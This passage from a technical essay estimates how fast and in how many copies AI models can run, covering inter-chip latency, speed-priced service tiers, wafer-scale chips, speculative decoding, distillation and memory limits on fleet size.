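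Most of his simplifications make the speeds too high. The formula leaves out the fixed delay at the start of every all-reduce, which matters most for small models. He assumes short texts, so the formula ignores the KV cache. He also assumes that the network can carry any amount of data, which implausibly implies that the cost per token at top speed is only about three times the lowest possible cost of the arithmetic.

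However, the formula may underestimate speed because it assumes that chips never read weights while they wait for messages. With enough chips, each could load its slice of the next layer into on-chip cache while it waits. For Llama 2 70B, 35 chips would have enough combined cache to hold a whole layer, and most of the message delay could then overlap with reading.

Erdil's fuller model adds the KV cache, limited network capacity and more realistic delays. Each all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds before any data moves, plus 1.2 microseconds for each further chip in the same server and 10 for each doubling of the number of servers. Each kernel launch adds another 4 microseconds. For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, the predicted maximum is 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s, half the roughly 308 that the simple formula gives. The predicted maximum for the A100, the H100's predecessor, is 132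 tokens per second, so the H100 is only 15% faster despite having 64% more memory bandwidth.

### Faster all-reduces

Both versions of the model assume roughly the delays of Nvidia's standard communication software, but engineers have since reduced those delays. Chips in modern servers connect through switches, so each chip can send its partial result to all the others at once instead of passing it around a ring. This takes one round of communication regardless of the number of chips, but the total data sent grows with that number, so the method works best for short messages.

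Shen, Korzh and colleagues at ETH Zürich and Nvidia found in *Every μs Matters* (2026) that much of the remaining delay came from barriers, extra rounds in which the chips confirm that they are all ready. Each barrier takes more than a microsecond, and many all-reduces use two. The researchers removed the need for barriers by making the data itself show when it has arrived. On four of Nvidia's GB200 chips, their small all-reduce took 2.37 microseconds, which is close to the minimum the hardware allows. The standard ring took 11.0, close to the 10.4 that Erdil's fuller model gives for four chips in one server.

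Even this shorter delay limits speed. If each of the 320 all-reduces in a pass through Llama 3 70B took 2.37 microseconds, together they would take 0.76 milliseconds. The model then could not exceed about 1,300 tokens per second, even with unlimited memory bandwidth. With two all-reduces per layer instead of four, the limit would be about 2,600.

Newer chips don't always lower this delay. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, measured a one-kilobyte all-reduce at 2.54 microseconds on H100s, 2.46 on the newer H200 and 3.33 on the B300, the newest of the three. Their method, which also removes barriers, cut all-reduce times on eight B300s by a median of 29%, but the time per token fell by only 2 to 7%. In a typical workload they profiled, all-reduces took 11% of decoding time. This is consistent with Erdil's formula, in which messages take 18% of the time for Llama 3 70B on 8 chips and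 62% on 26. All-reduces become the main limit only when an operator tries to run the model as fast as possible.

The short delays also apply only between chips in the same fast-linked group. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's standard all-reduce is fast within a server but scales poorly across servers. Shen and colleagues note that manufacturers are making the fast-linked groups larger, which should let more chips share a model before slow communication between groups becomes a problem.

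### How fast future hardware could be

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast decode could run on present and future chips if engineers removed every avoidable inefficiency. Its model, LIMINAL, takes the longer of the reading and arithmetic times and adds the time chips spend synchronising. It assumes three synchronisations per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in small groups of chips and 1.5 microseconds in groups of more than 16. The table gives its results for a single copy with a context of about 4,000 tokens, one-byte weights and chips that read 4 terabytes per second.

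| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 52 | 196 | 661 |

(The DeepSeek-V3 figures assume that the chips read every expert on each pass, so they are too low for a copy running alone.)

Llama 3 70B is about nine times as fast here as in Erdil's table, mainly because LIMINAL assumes a shorter delay. For 128 chips, Erdil's ring formula gives about 21 microseconds per all-reduce, 14 times LIMINAL's 1.5 microseconds. The measurements by Shen and by Wang, at 2.4 to 3.3 microseconds, are much closer to LIMINAL's figure, but they come from chips in a single fast-linked group. LIMINAL takes its delays from other kinds of fast hardware. Even with a delay of 1.5 microseconds, synchronisation takes about three quarters of the time per token for Llama 3 70B on 128 chips.

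Davies and colleagues conclude that faster memory will be largely wasted unless each synchronisation takes around a microsecond. With memory technologies now in development, they expect large models to reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for one user, even with a context of 128,000 tokens. They do not think better hardware alone can reach 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed, each token takes 100 microseconds. Llama 3 70B needs 240 synchronisations per token, so even at 0.42 microseconds each they would leave no time for reading weights. Reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that do more of the work in parallel.

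The paper's own checks show that LIMINAL's estimates are optimistic. For one matrix multiplication on an H100, LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but the chip took 736, mainly because of launch overhead and poor preloading of data. In a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, three models ran at 44 to 64% of the speeds LIMINAL predicted. If the shortfall were the same for Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, the estimate of 2,100 tokens per second would fall to roughly 900 to 1,300.

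By AI 2027's convention, 2,000 tokens per second is 150 times human speed, and 900 is about 68 times. The scenario's factor of 50 is therefore within these limits, at least for a model no larger than Llama 3 70B. Running at 1,000 times human speed would require about 13,000 tokens per second, well beyond what Davies and colleagues think hardware can deliver for current model designs.

Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) agree in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that memory and the delay between chips, rather than arithmetic, are the main obstacles to faster decoding. They point out that between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold but their memory bandwidth only 17-fold. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use also became about 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of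 bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth is still growing. By their figures, Nvidia's Rubin chip, with eight stacks of the memory introduced in 2026, could read about 16 terabytes per second, five times as much as an H100. Under Erdil's simple formula, this would raise Llama 3 70B's speed from 235 to about 450 tokens per second, using nine chips. Keeping the H100's memory but cutting the hop time to a fifth would instead raise the speed to about 650 tokens per second, using 76 chips.

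Ma and Patterson therefore want designers to prioritize reducing network delays over increasing network capacity. They suggest layouts in which messages need fewer hops, and switches that add up partial results in transit. They also propose stacking memory and processors vertically, which raises bandwidth, and adding high-capacity flash memory. Fewer chips could then hold a model, and messages would travel shorter distances. They add that if a model can tolerate small errors, a chip could use an earlier result instead of waiting for a late message.

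## Ways to run a copy faster, and their price

Erdil's formula splits the time a copy needs for one token into time spent passing messages between chips and time spent reading weights. Operators can shorten the reading time by serving fewer copies in each batch, spreading the model over more chips, or keeping the weights in faster memory. They can also generate several tokens per pass or switch to a smaller model. Most of these methods use more hardware per token, so the same chips run fewer copies.

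### Smaller batches and more chips

*Cerebras faster tokens please*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes changing the batch size as the main way to trade throughput for speed on given hardware. Small batches give no speedup in Erdil's calculation for short texts, but they help with long texts, when the KV caches can make up most of the data the chips read.

When eight H100s serve ten copies of Llama 3 70B, each with 128,000 tokens of earlier text, the chips read 140 gigabytes of weights and ten 43-gigabyte caches on every pass, or 570 gigabytes in all. Reading takes 21.6 milliseconds and messages between the chips add about 1.2, so each copy generates 44 tokens per second. A copy running alone requires reading only 183 gigabytes per pass and generates 123 tokens per second. That is 2.8 times as fast, but the eight chips' total output falls from about 440 tokens per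 second to 123.

Adding chips also reduces each chip's throughput. By Erdil's formula, going from 8 H100s to 26 increases Llama 3 70B's speed by 53% but cuts the tokens generated per chip by more than half.

Newer hardware loses a smaller share of its total throughput when each user gets faster output. SemiAnalysis compares H100s with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the later Blackwell generation. The rack achieves 20 times the H100s' throughput when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. So if tripling the speed halved the rack's throughput, the H100s would lose nine tenths of theirs. One likely reason is that the rack has fast links between all 72 chips, while an H100 server links only eight this way.

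### Paid speed tiers

In 2026 AI companies began selling their best models at several speeds, and their price lists show roughly what speed costs. Anthropic introduced its fast mode in February with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude* that it offered 2.5 times the speed for six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* gives the same speed-up for the later Opus 4.8, at $50 per million output tokens. In late 2026 *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's strongest public model, gives the same ratio of up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price.

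OpenAI offers similar terms. According to its *Fast mode*, GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in the summer of 2026, runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI also has a faster tier, Ultrafast. For GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model that followed, Ultrafast runs on Blackwell chips and generates up to 300 tokens per second. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, puts this at up to 8 times standard speed, which is the maximum in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers who call the model from their own software get up to 6 times standard speed. Ultrafast output for GPT-6 Astra is priced at $300 per million tokens in OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, compared with $50 at standard speed.

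| Service | Speed relative to standard | Price relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2.5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 2.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 2.5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 6 or 8 | 6 |

Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI discounts background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. The extra time lets an operator fill its batches and use chips that would otherwise be idle.

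However, price ratios are not a reliable measure of cost ratios. Anthropic cut the price of its faster service from six times the standard price to twice while the speed-up stayed the same, which could reflect better software, a lower profit margin or both. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March, although the cost of serving it is very unlikely to double overnight. The cost ratio can also be higher than the price ratio. Suppose a million standard tokens cost OpenAI $10 to generate and sell for $50, while a million Ultrafast tokens cost $200 and sell for $300. Customers would then pay six times as much for tokens that cost 20 times as much to generate.

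The advertised speeds are also maximums. The speeds OpenAI gives imply that GPT-5.6 Sol's standard rate is about 54 tokens per second and that Fast mode should reach about 134. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers only that, 99% of the time, the median request will run at more than 80 tokens per second.

Part of the speedup doesn't reduce throughput. Harris quotes OpenAI engineers who used the company's own models to improve the software that runs on Nvidia's chips, including the kernels. Better kernels shorten the launch overhead that Chen measured and speed up every copy in the batch. This is an early, modest case of AI labour making AI faster on the same hardware, which Aschenbrenner expects to happen on a much larger scale.

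Anthropic recommends its fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks (*Fast mode*). A laboratory racing to build a successor model would have both long autonomous tasks and a tight deadline, so it would probably reserve the fast copies for tasks that must finish before other work can continue.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

An H100 keeps a model's weights in stacks of memory beside the processor. SRAM, the memory built into the processor, is far faster but takes up so much area that an ordinary chip has only tens of megabytes of it. Cerebras therefore makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, which is about the size of a dinner plate and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the newest version's memory bandwidth as 43,000 terabytes per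 second. That is about 13,000 times an H100's, and enough to read all of the wafer's memory in about a microsecond.

This nearly removes the reading term from Erdil's formula, and the design also reduces the time spent on messages. Cerebras splits a large model across wafers, each of which runs a few layers and passes the result to the next (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). The cores on a wafer still have to combine partial results, but they do so over the silicon instead of cables and switches. A pass through the model therefore needs one hop per wafer between separate processors, whereas Llama 3 70B on H100s needs up to 320 all-reduces. A hop takes as little as 2 microseconds in the CS-4, a three-wafer rack that Cerebras (2026) introduced in August. Groq's chips, which Nvidia now sells in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, also rely on SRAM.

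The best independent measurement is for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis timed it at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used ordinary AI chips, and 23 times as fast as the median one. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers, 14 times the standard speed. Only a select group of customers could use it, and OpenAI said it would widen access as capacity grew.

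Other figures come from Cerebras alone. It reports speeds of 3,400 to 4,400 tokens per second for small open models. Extrapolating from internal tests, it also expects the CS-4 to exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives a 2027 target of up to 5,000 tokens per second on the largest models with the next system, the CS-5. The table compares these speeds with a person's, using AI 2027's rate of 800 tokens per minute.

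| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | 56 | Company figure |
| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | 74 | Independent measurement |
| Small open models | 3,400–4,400 | 255–330 | Company figures |
| Models above 10 trillion parameters, CS-4 | over 1,000 | 75 | Company extrapolation |
| Largest models, CS-5 | up to 5,000 | 375 | Company target for 2027 |

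By August 2026, one of the leading models was available at 667 tokens per second, which AI 2027 describes as 50 times human speed.

This speed requires more hardware. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits per weight, takes up 5 terabytes. About 63 H100s have that much memory. On Cerebras hardware, the model would fill 114 wafers, or 38 CS-4 racks. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites an estimate of 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack, so 38 racks would draw about 5 megawatts. In practice the model would need more than 114 wafers, because the weights would leave only 16 gigabytes for all the KV caches together. One copy of the far smaller Llama 3 70B needs more than twice that for a long text.

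The 38 racks would serve many copies at once. While one copy's token is on the tenth wafer, another's can be on the ninth, so the operator needs at least 114 copies in progress to keep every wafer busy. But the operator has to buy all 38 racks before the first copy can run, which is a large commitment for one set of weights. An operator with fewer wafers can't run the model this way at all, whereas ordinary AI chips could run it slowly.

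The extrapolation to 10 trillion parameters looks physically possible, but only for a mixture of experts, which most very large models now are. At 1,000 tokens per second, each token takes one millisecond. The 114 hops use 0.23 milliseconds, and reading every weight would use about 0.12 milliseconds. At the previous system's 5 microseconds per hop, the hops alone would have taken 0.57 milliseconds. Arithmetic is a tighter limit. The Next Web gives a wafer's ordinary rate as 25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that rate, a model that used all 10 trillion weights would need 0.8 milliseconds per token, which together with the hops is slightly more than a millisecond. A mixture of experts needs less arithmetic because it uses only some of its weights for each token. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses an estimated 50 billion per token, according to *Kimi K3 reveals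 how a giant frontier AI model works*.

The CS-5 target of 5,000 tokens per second is harder to judge, because whether it is feasible depends on the model's size. The target allows 200 microseconds per token. A model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on 32 of today's wafers and need only 64 microseconds for hops, so the target seems conceivable for models of a few trillion parameters. For a model of 10 trillion, the 114 hops on today's wafers would take 228 microseconds, so reaching the target would require wafers with more memory, faster links or more than one token per pass.

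Cerebras also gained speed by running the same chip at a higher clock rate. The Next Web reports that the CS-4's wafers appear to be the previous design at twice the frequency, and Cerebras says each receives twice the power. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) find in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that, despite the extra power, the system doubles the speed per user at about the same cost as before. Cerebras's claim of 30 times the speed of other hardware is less reliable because it is based on one fairly small model and a comparison with systems the company did not name.

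### Drafting tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding gets more tokens out of each pass of the large model while leaving the time per pass roughly the same. A small, fast draft model writes the next g tokens one at a time. The large model can then check them all in a single pass because the text already exists, as with a prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

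Suppose each drafted token has the same chance, a, of passing the check. A pass always yields at least one token. It yields at least two if the first drafted token passes, which has probability a, at least three with probability a², and so on up to g + 1 tokens with probability a<sup>g</sup>. The expected yield is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + a + a² + … + a<sup>g</sup> = (1 − a<sup>g+1</sup>) / (1 − a)

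With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, the large model yields (1 − 0.328)/0.2, or 3.36, tokens per pass. Drafting also takes time. If the draft model takes 5% as long to produce a token as the large model takes to run a pass, one round takes as long as 1.2 passes and the speed-up is 2.8 times.

| Acceptance rate | Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | Speed-up after drafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
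| 60% | 4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

The yield can't exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate, however many tokens the draft model writes. At an acceptance rate of 80%, that limit is 5. At 60%, drafting eight tokens is slower than drafting four. Acceptance rates depend on the text. Routine code is easy to predict, but a small model is likely to miss a surprising step in an argument, so the method probably helps least with the most original work.

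Speculative decoding need not change the probabilities of the large model's output. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the large model's. The program accepts a drafted x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it picks a replacement token x with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Token x therefore appears through acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and through replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). These add up to p(x), the same probability as when the large model runs alone.

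DeepSeek's V3 model uses a form of speculative decoding that drafts one extra token per pass. The 2024 DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives an acceptance rate of 85 to 90% and a speed-up of 1.8 times. By the formula, that acceptance rate yields an average of 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass.

The method adds little time to each pass when the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, as it does with small batches. In the example with four drafted tokens, the large model processes five positions to gain 3.36 tokens, which takes about 50% more arithmetic per token. In a large batch, that extra arithmetic slows each pass. An H100 can serve about 300 copies before arithmetic becomes the limit, but only about 60 if each copy processes five tokens per pass.

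Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding, because different tokens use different experts. By Erdil's formula for DeepSeek-V3, checking five tokens together requires reading about 15% of the experts' weights, against 3% for one token. A copy running alone therefore reads 4.7 times as much to produce an average of 3.36 tokens, and saves nothing on those weights. It still saves on messages, launch overhead and the weights that all tokens share. Neighbouring tokens may also choose some of the same experts, in which case the copy would read fewer weights.

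### Writing many tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and fills in or revises many of them on each pass until the text is complete, rather than writing from left to right. If it finishes a block of 256 tokens in 64 passes, it averages four tokens per pass.

Choosing several tokens at the same time lowers quality. Suppose a sentence could name either New York or Los Angeles. A model that chooses both words in one pass picks each without knowing the other, and may write "New Angeles". More passes reduce such errors but also reduce the speedup. The method also uses much more arithmetic, since each pass processes the whole block. In the example, the model processes 64 positions for every finished token. A chip with spare arithmetic capacity can do much of this extra work without slowing down, but one serving a large batch can't.

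Google DeepMind reported 1,479 tokens per second for its experimental Gemini Diffusion in May 2025. In the company's comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, Gemini Diffusion scored 30.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, against 28.5% for Flash-Lite. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 40.4%, against 56.5%. Both models were far weaker than the best of the time, so the comparison doesn't show whether a frontier model could use the method without losing ability. Long chains of reasoning seem hardest for the method, because later steps depend on earlier ones that the model has not yet settled.

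### Distilling a smaller model

Under Erdil's square-root rule, a model with a quarter of the weights runs about twice as fast. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can keep more of the larger model's ability than ordinary training would. The smaller size also raises throughput, so an operator gets faster copies and more of them, but each copy is less able.

DeepSeek measured the loss in its January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The table gives their scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond.

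| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter model should run about twice as fast as the 32-billion one under the square-root rule. The loss in accuracy is modest for the 32-billion model and severe for the 7-billion one. School mathematics with a single checkable answer is a favourable test for small models, so research work would probably show a bigger gap.

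Companies now sell families of models in different sizes, though they rarely disclose how they trained the smaller ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, as close to Astra in performance. In tests by Artificial Analysis that Cerebras cites, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash generated 181 tokens per second, about three times the speed of the larger models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The saving is worthwhile to a laboratory that wants automated researchers only if the smaller model can still do the research.

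### The exchange rate between speed and copies

When Steinhardt timed GPT-4 in April 2023, it generated about 8 tokens per second. In mid-2026, leading models generated 50 to 60 tokens per second at standard speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, for example, lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast generates up to 300, about 37 times GPT-4's speed, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers is about 90 times as fast as GPT-4 was. Most of that increase comes from services that use more or different hardware for each token.

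We can use the price lists to roughly estimate how many copies an operator gives up to run each one faster, assuming that price is proportional to the chip time each token uses. Suppose a fleet can run 100,000 copies at 50 tokens per second.

| Mode | Tokens per second per copy | Chip time per token | Fleet throughput (tokens per second) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 1 | 5 million | 100,000 |
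| Fast | 125 | 2 | 2.5 million | 20,000 |
| Ultrafast | 300 | 6 | 0.83 million | 2,800 |

Judging by prices, making each copy six times as fast reduces the fleet's throughput to a sixth and the number of copies to a thirty-sixth. Under Steinhardt's rule, the loss would be smaller, with 41% of the throughput remaining instead of 17%. The true loss could be larger or smaller than prices imply, and better chips and software should reduce it. But at these prices, a forecast that combines the number of copies possible at standard speed with the speed of the fastest service would overstate the available AI labour by a factor of 36.

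## How many copies a stock of chips can run

The last table assumed a fleet of 100,000 copies as an example. To estimate the size of a real fleet, forecasters usually divide the available computing power by the computing power one copy needs. Chips that together do 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second could run ten million copies that need 10<sup>13</sup> each. This method counts only arithmetic, but each copy also needs memory for its KV cache, and the chips have to read that cache again for every token. When copies work with long texts, memory usually limits their number well before arithmetic does.

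### Why training compute buys so many copies

Training a model with n weights on D tokens takes about 6nD FLOP, because working out how to adjust the weights costs about 4n per token on top of the forward pass. Generating a token costs only the forward pass's 2n, so the arithmetic of the training run could instead generate

6nD / 2n = 3D tokens

If generation uses the chips' arithmetic as fully as training does, the chips that trained a model on D tokens can generate about 3D tokens in the time training took, because training takes about three times as much computation per token. This holds for a model of any size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which gives 900 billion generated tokens, the same as Steinhardt's figure. If training took T seconds and each copy generates v tokens per second, the chips can run 3D/(Tv) copies at once. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in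 100 days, that is about 130,000 copies at 40 tokens per second.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated in this way that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words per second. He assumed that each later generation would have ten times as many weights and train on ten times as much text. Under those assumptions, the number of copies would rise tenfold per generation, to 3 million for the next model and 30 million for the one after.

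Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, is much larger: whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky took the compute figures from a forecasting report in which training such a system takes far more compute than running it. For instance, a system that took 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second to run would get about 320 million years of running time from its training compute. The number of copies the chips could run at once depends on how long training took. They could run about 320 million if it took a year, three times as many if it took four months, and half as many if it took two years.

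In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that the clusters he expects by about 2027 could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much each forecaster expects the compute per token to grow. Suppose the first human-level model takes 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, and training lasts 100 days. The chips must then deliver 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second. The estimates in the table start from Davidson's figure of 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token for GPT-4 and assume that each copy runs at 800 tokens per minute, AI 2027's figure for human speed.

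| Growth in cost per token since GPT-4 | FLOP per token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| None (Aschenbrenner's assumption) | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.7 billion |
| With the square root of training compute (Davidson's) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 17 million |
| In proportion to training compute | 10<sup>16</sup> | 170,000 |

Some forecasters instead start from the brain's computing rate, commonly guessed at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. If a human-level copy needs that much, the same chips would run 23 million copies.

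The last row of the table is the least likely, because developers would have to build ever larger models without adding any training text. The first row holds only if steady efficiency gains cancel out all the growth in model size. Prices have fallen fast enough to make that conceivable, but the figure still does not account for memory.

### Memory for each copy

Consider a group of chips with arithmetic rate C, total memory M and total bandwidth B. They run a model with n weights that take up W bytes. Each copy has a cache of c bytes and generates v tokens per second. The number of copies can't exceed any of these:

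- C / (2nv), the limit from arithmetic;
- (M − W) / c, the limit from memory;
- (B/v − W) / c, the limit from bandwidth.

The usual method uses only the first. The table gives all three for eight H100s running Llama 3 70B at 40 tokens per second. Its cache sizes are scaled from Patel and Singh's figure of 43 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, and it leaves out delays between the chips.

| Text per copy (tokens) | Arithmetic limit | Memory limit | Bandwidth limit |
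|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 1,400 | 370 | 390 |
| 32,000 | 1,400 | 46 | 48 |
| 128,000 | 1,400 | 11 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 1 | 1 |

So arithmetic is the tightest limit only for copies that hold about a page and a half of text. A copy working on a large program or one that has been reasoning for an hour holds far more.

Devrandom's estimate of 1.2 million copies on the 24,000 H100s that trained Llama 3 assumes 50 copies per chip, or 400 on a group of eight. Those eight chips have 500 gigabytes left after loading the weights, so each copy gets 1.25 gigabytes, enough for about 3,700 tokens. If each copy needs room for 128,000 tokens, the group can hold 11 copies and the whole cluster about 33,000.

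The memory and bandwidth limits are nearly equal in the table because of the speed it assumes. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so copies that fill the memory can't run faster than about 41 tokens per second. To go faster, the operator has to leave memory empty. At 100 tokens per second, the eight chips have time to read only 264 gigabytes per token. The weights take 140 of those, and the rest is enough for two copies with 128,000 tokens each. The maximum speed with full memory may be lower on future chips, because memory is growing faster than bandwidth. By Dean's figures, the R200 Ultra, which Nvidia planned for 2027, would take 40 milliseconds to read its memory, limiting each copy to 25 tokens per second.

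Linking more chips leaves more memory per chip for caches, because the chips can share one set of weights. Two H100s holding Llama 3 70B have 20 gigabytes left for caches, or 10 per chip, while eight have 62 per chip. The effect is greater for larger models. AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many AI agents a system can serve at once. It uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large mixture-of-experts model, and NVIDIA gives its speed targets as 20 and 60 tokens per second for each agent. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4.

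That is a 41-fold difference between chips whose arithmetic speeds differ far less. NVIDIA attributes the difference to the fast links that join 72 of the newer chips. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so counting fleets in them misses much of what determines the number of copies. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposes an index that also covers memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

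Designers can also shrink the caches. Llama 3 70B stores an eighth as much per token as the original attention design would. Copies that work from the same text can also share the cache for it, so a thousand copies working on the same program don't each need their own cache of its code. Each copy still needs separate memory for what it writes.

### Long reasoning lowers the count

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so it needs more tokens per task and more memory per copy. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models and used 5 to 30% of their arithmetic capacity. Combined with figures for ChatGPT's traffic, these estimates suggest that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day.

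A person who thinks at Steinhardt's 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the chips' daily token output by that figure gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a working day. At that rate, the same output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The brain-based method gives about 100,000 for the same chips.

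The second approach is better for this purpose because it compares tokens with finished work. However, it covers only tasks that the model could already do, and newer models may need more or fewer tokens for the same task.

Agents also reread a great deal, because each time an agent uses a tool, its software sends the whole history back to the model along with the result. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, used 7.3 trillion tokens, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were earlier text they had already seen. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports the same pattern in a test that SemiAnalysis built from real coding sessions, where texts run to more than a million tokens and more than 95% of what the model has to read is already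 in its cache.

An estimate of the number of copies based on all tokens processed would count rereading as new thinking. Rereading from a cache takes little arithmetic, but the cache occupies memory even while the agent waits for a test to finish, unless the operator moves the cache to slower storage or deletes it and processes the text again later.

### An estimate for OpenAI's chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, and it gave the figures as electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's figures into H100-equivalents and estimates the capacity of four other developers from company filings, analysts' reports and data-centre records.

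| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had been 386,000 H100-equivalents a year earlier. In 2025 it used about half its capacity to serve customers and half for research and training, so about 870,000 H100-equivalents were running models for customers by the end of the year.

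The number of copies those chips could run depends on the model and on the mix of chips. A Blackwell chip such as the GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one. If the 870,000 H100-equivalents were all GB300s, there would be about 350,000 chips.

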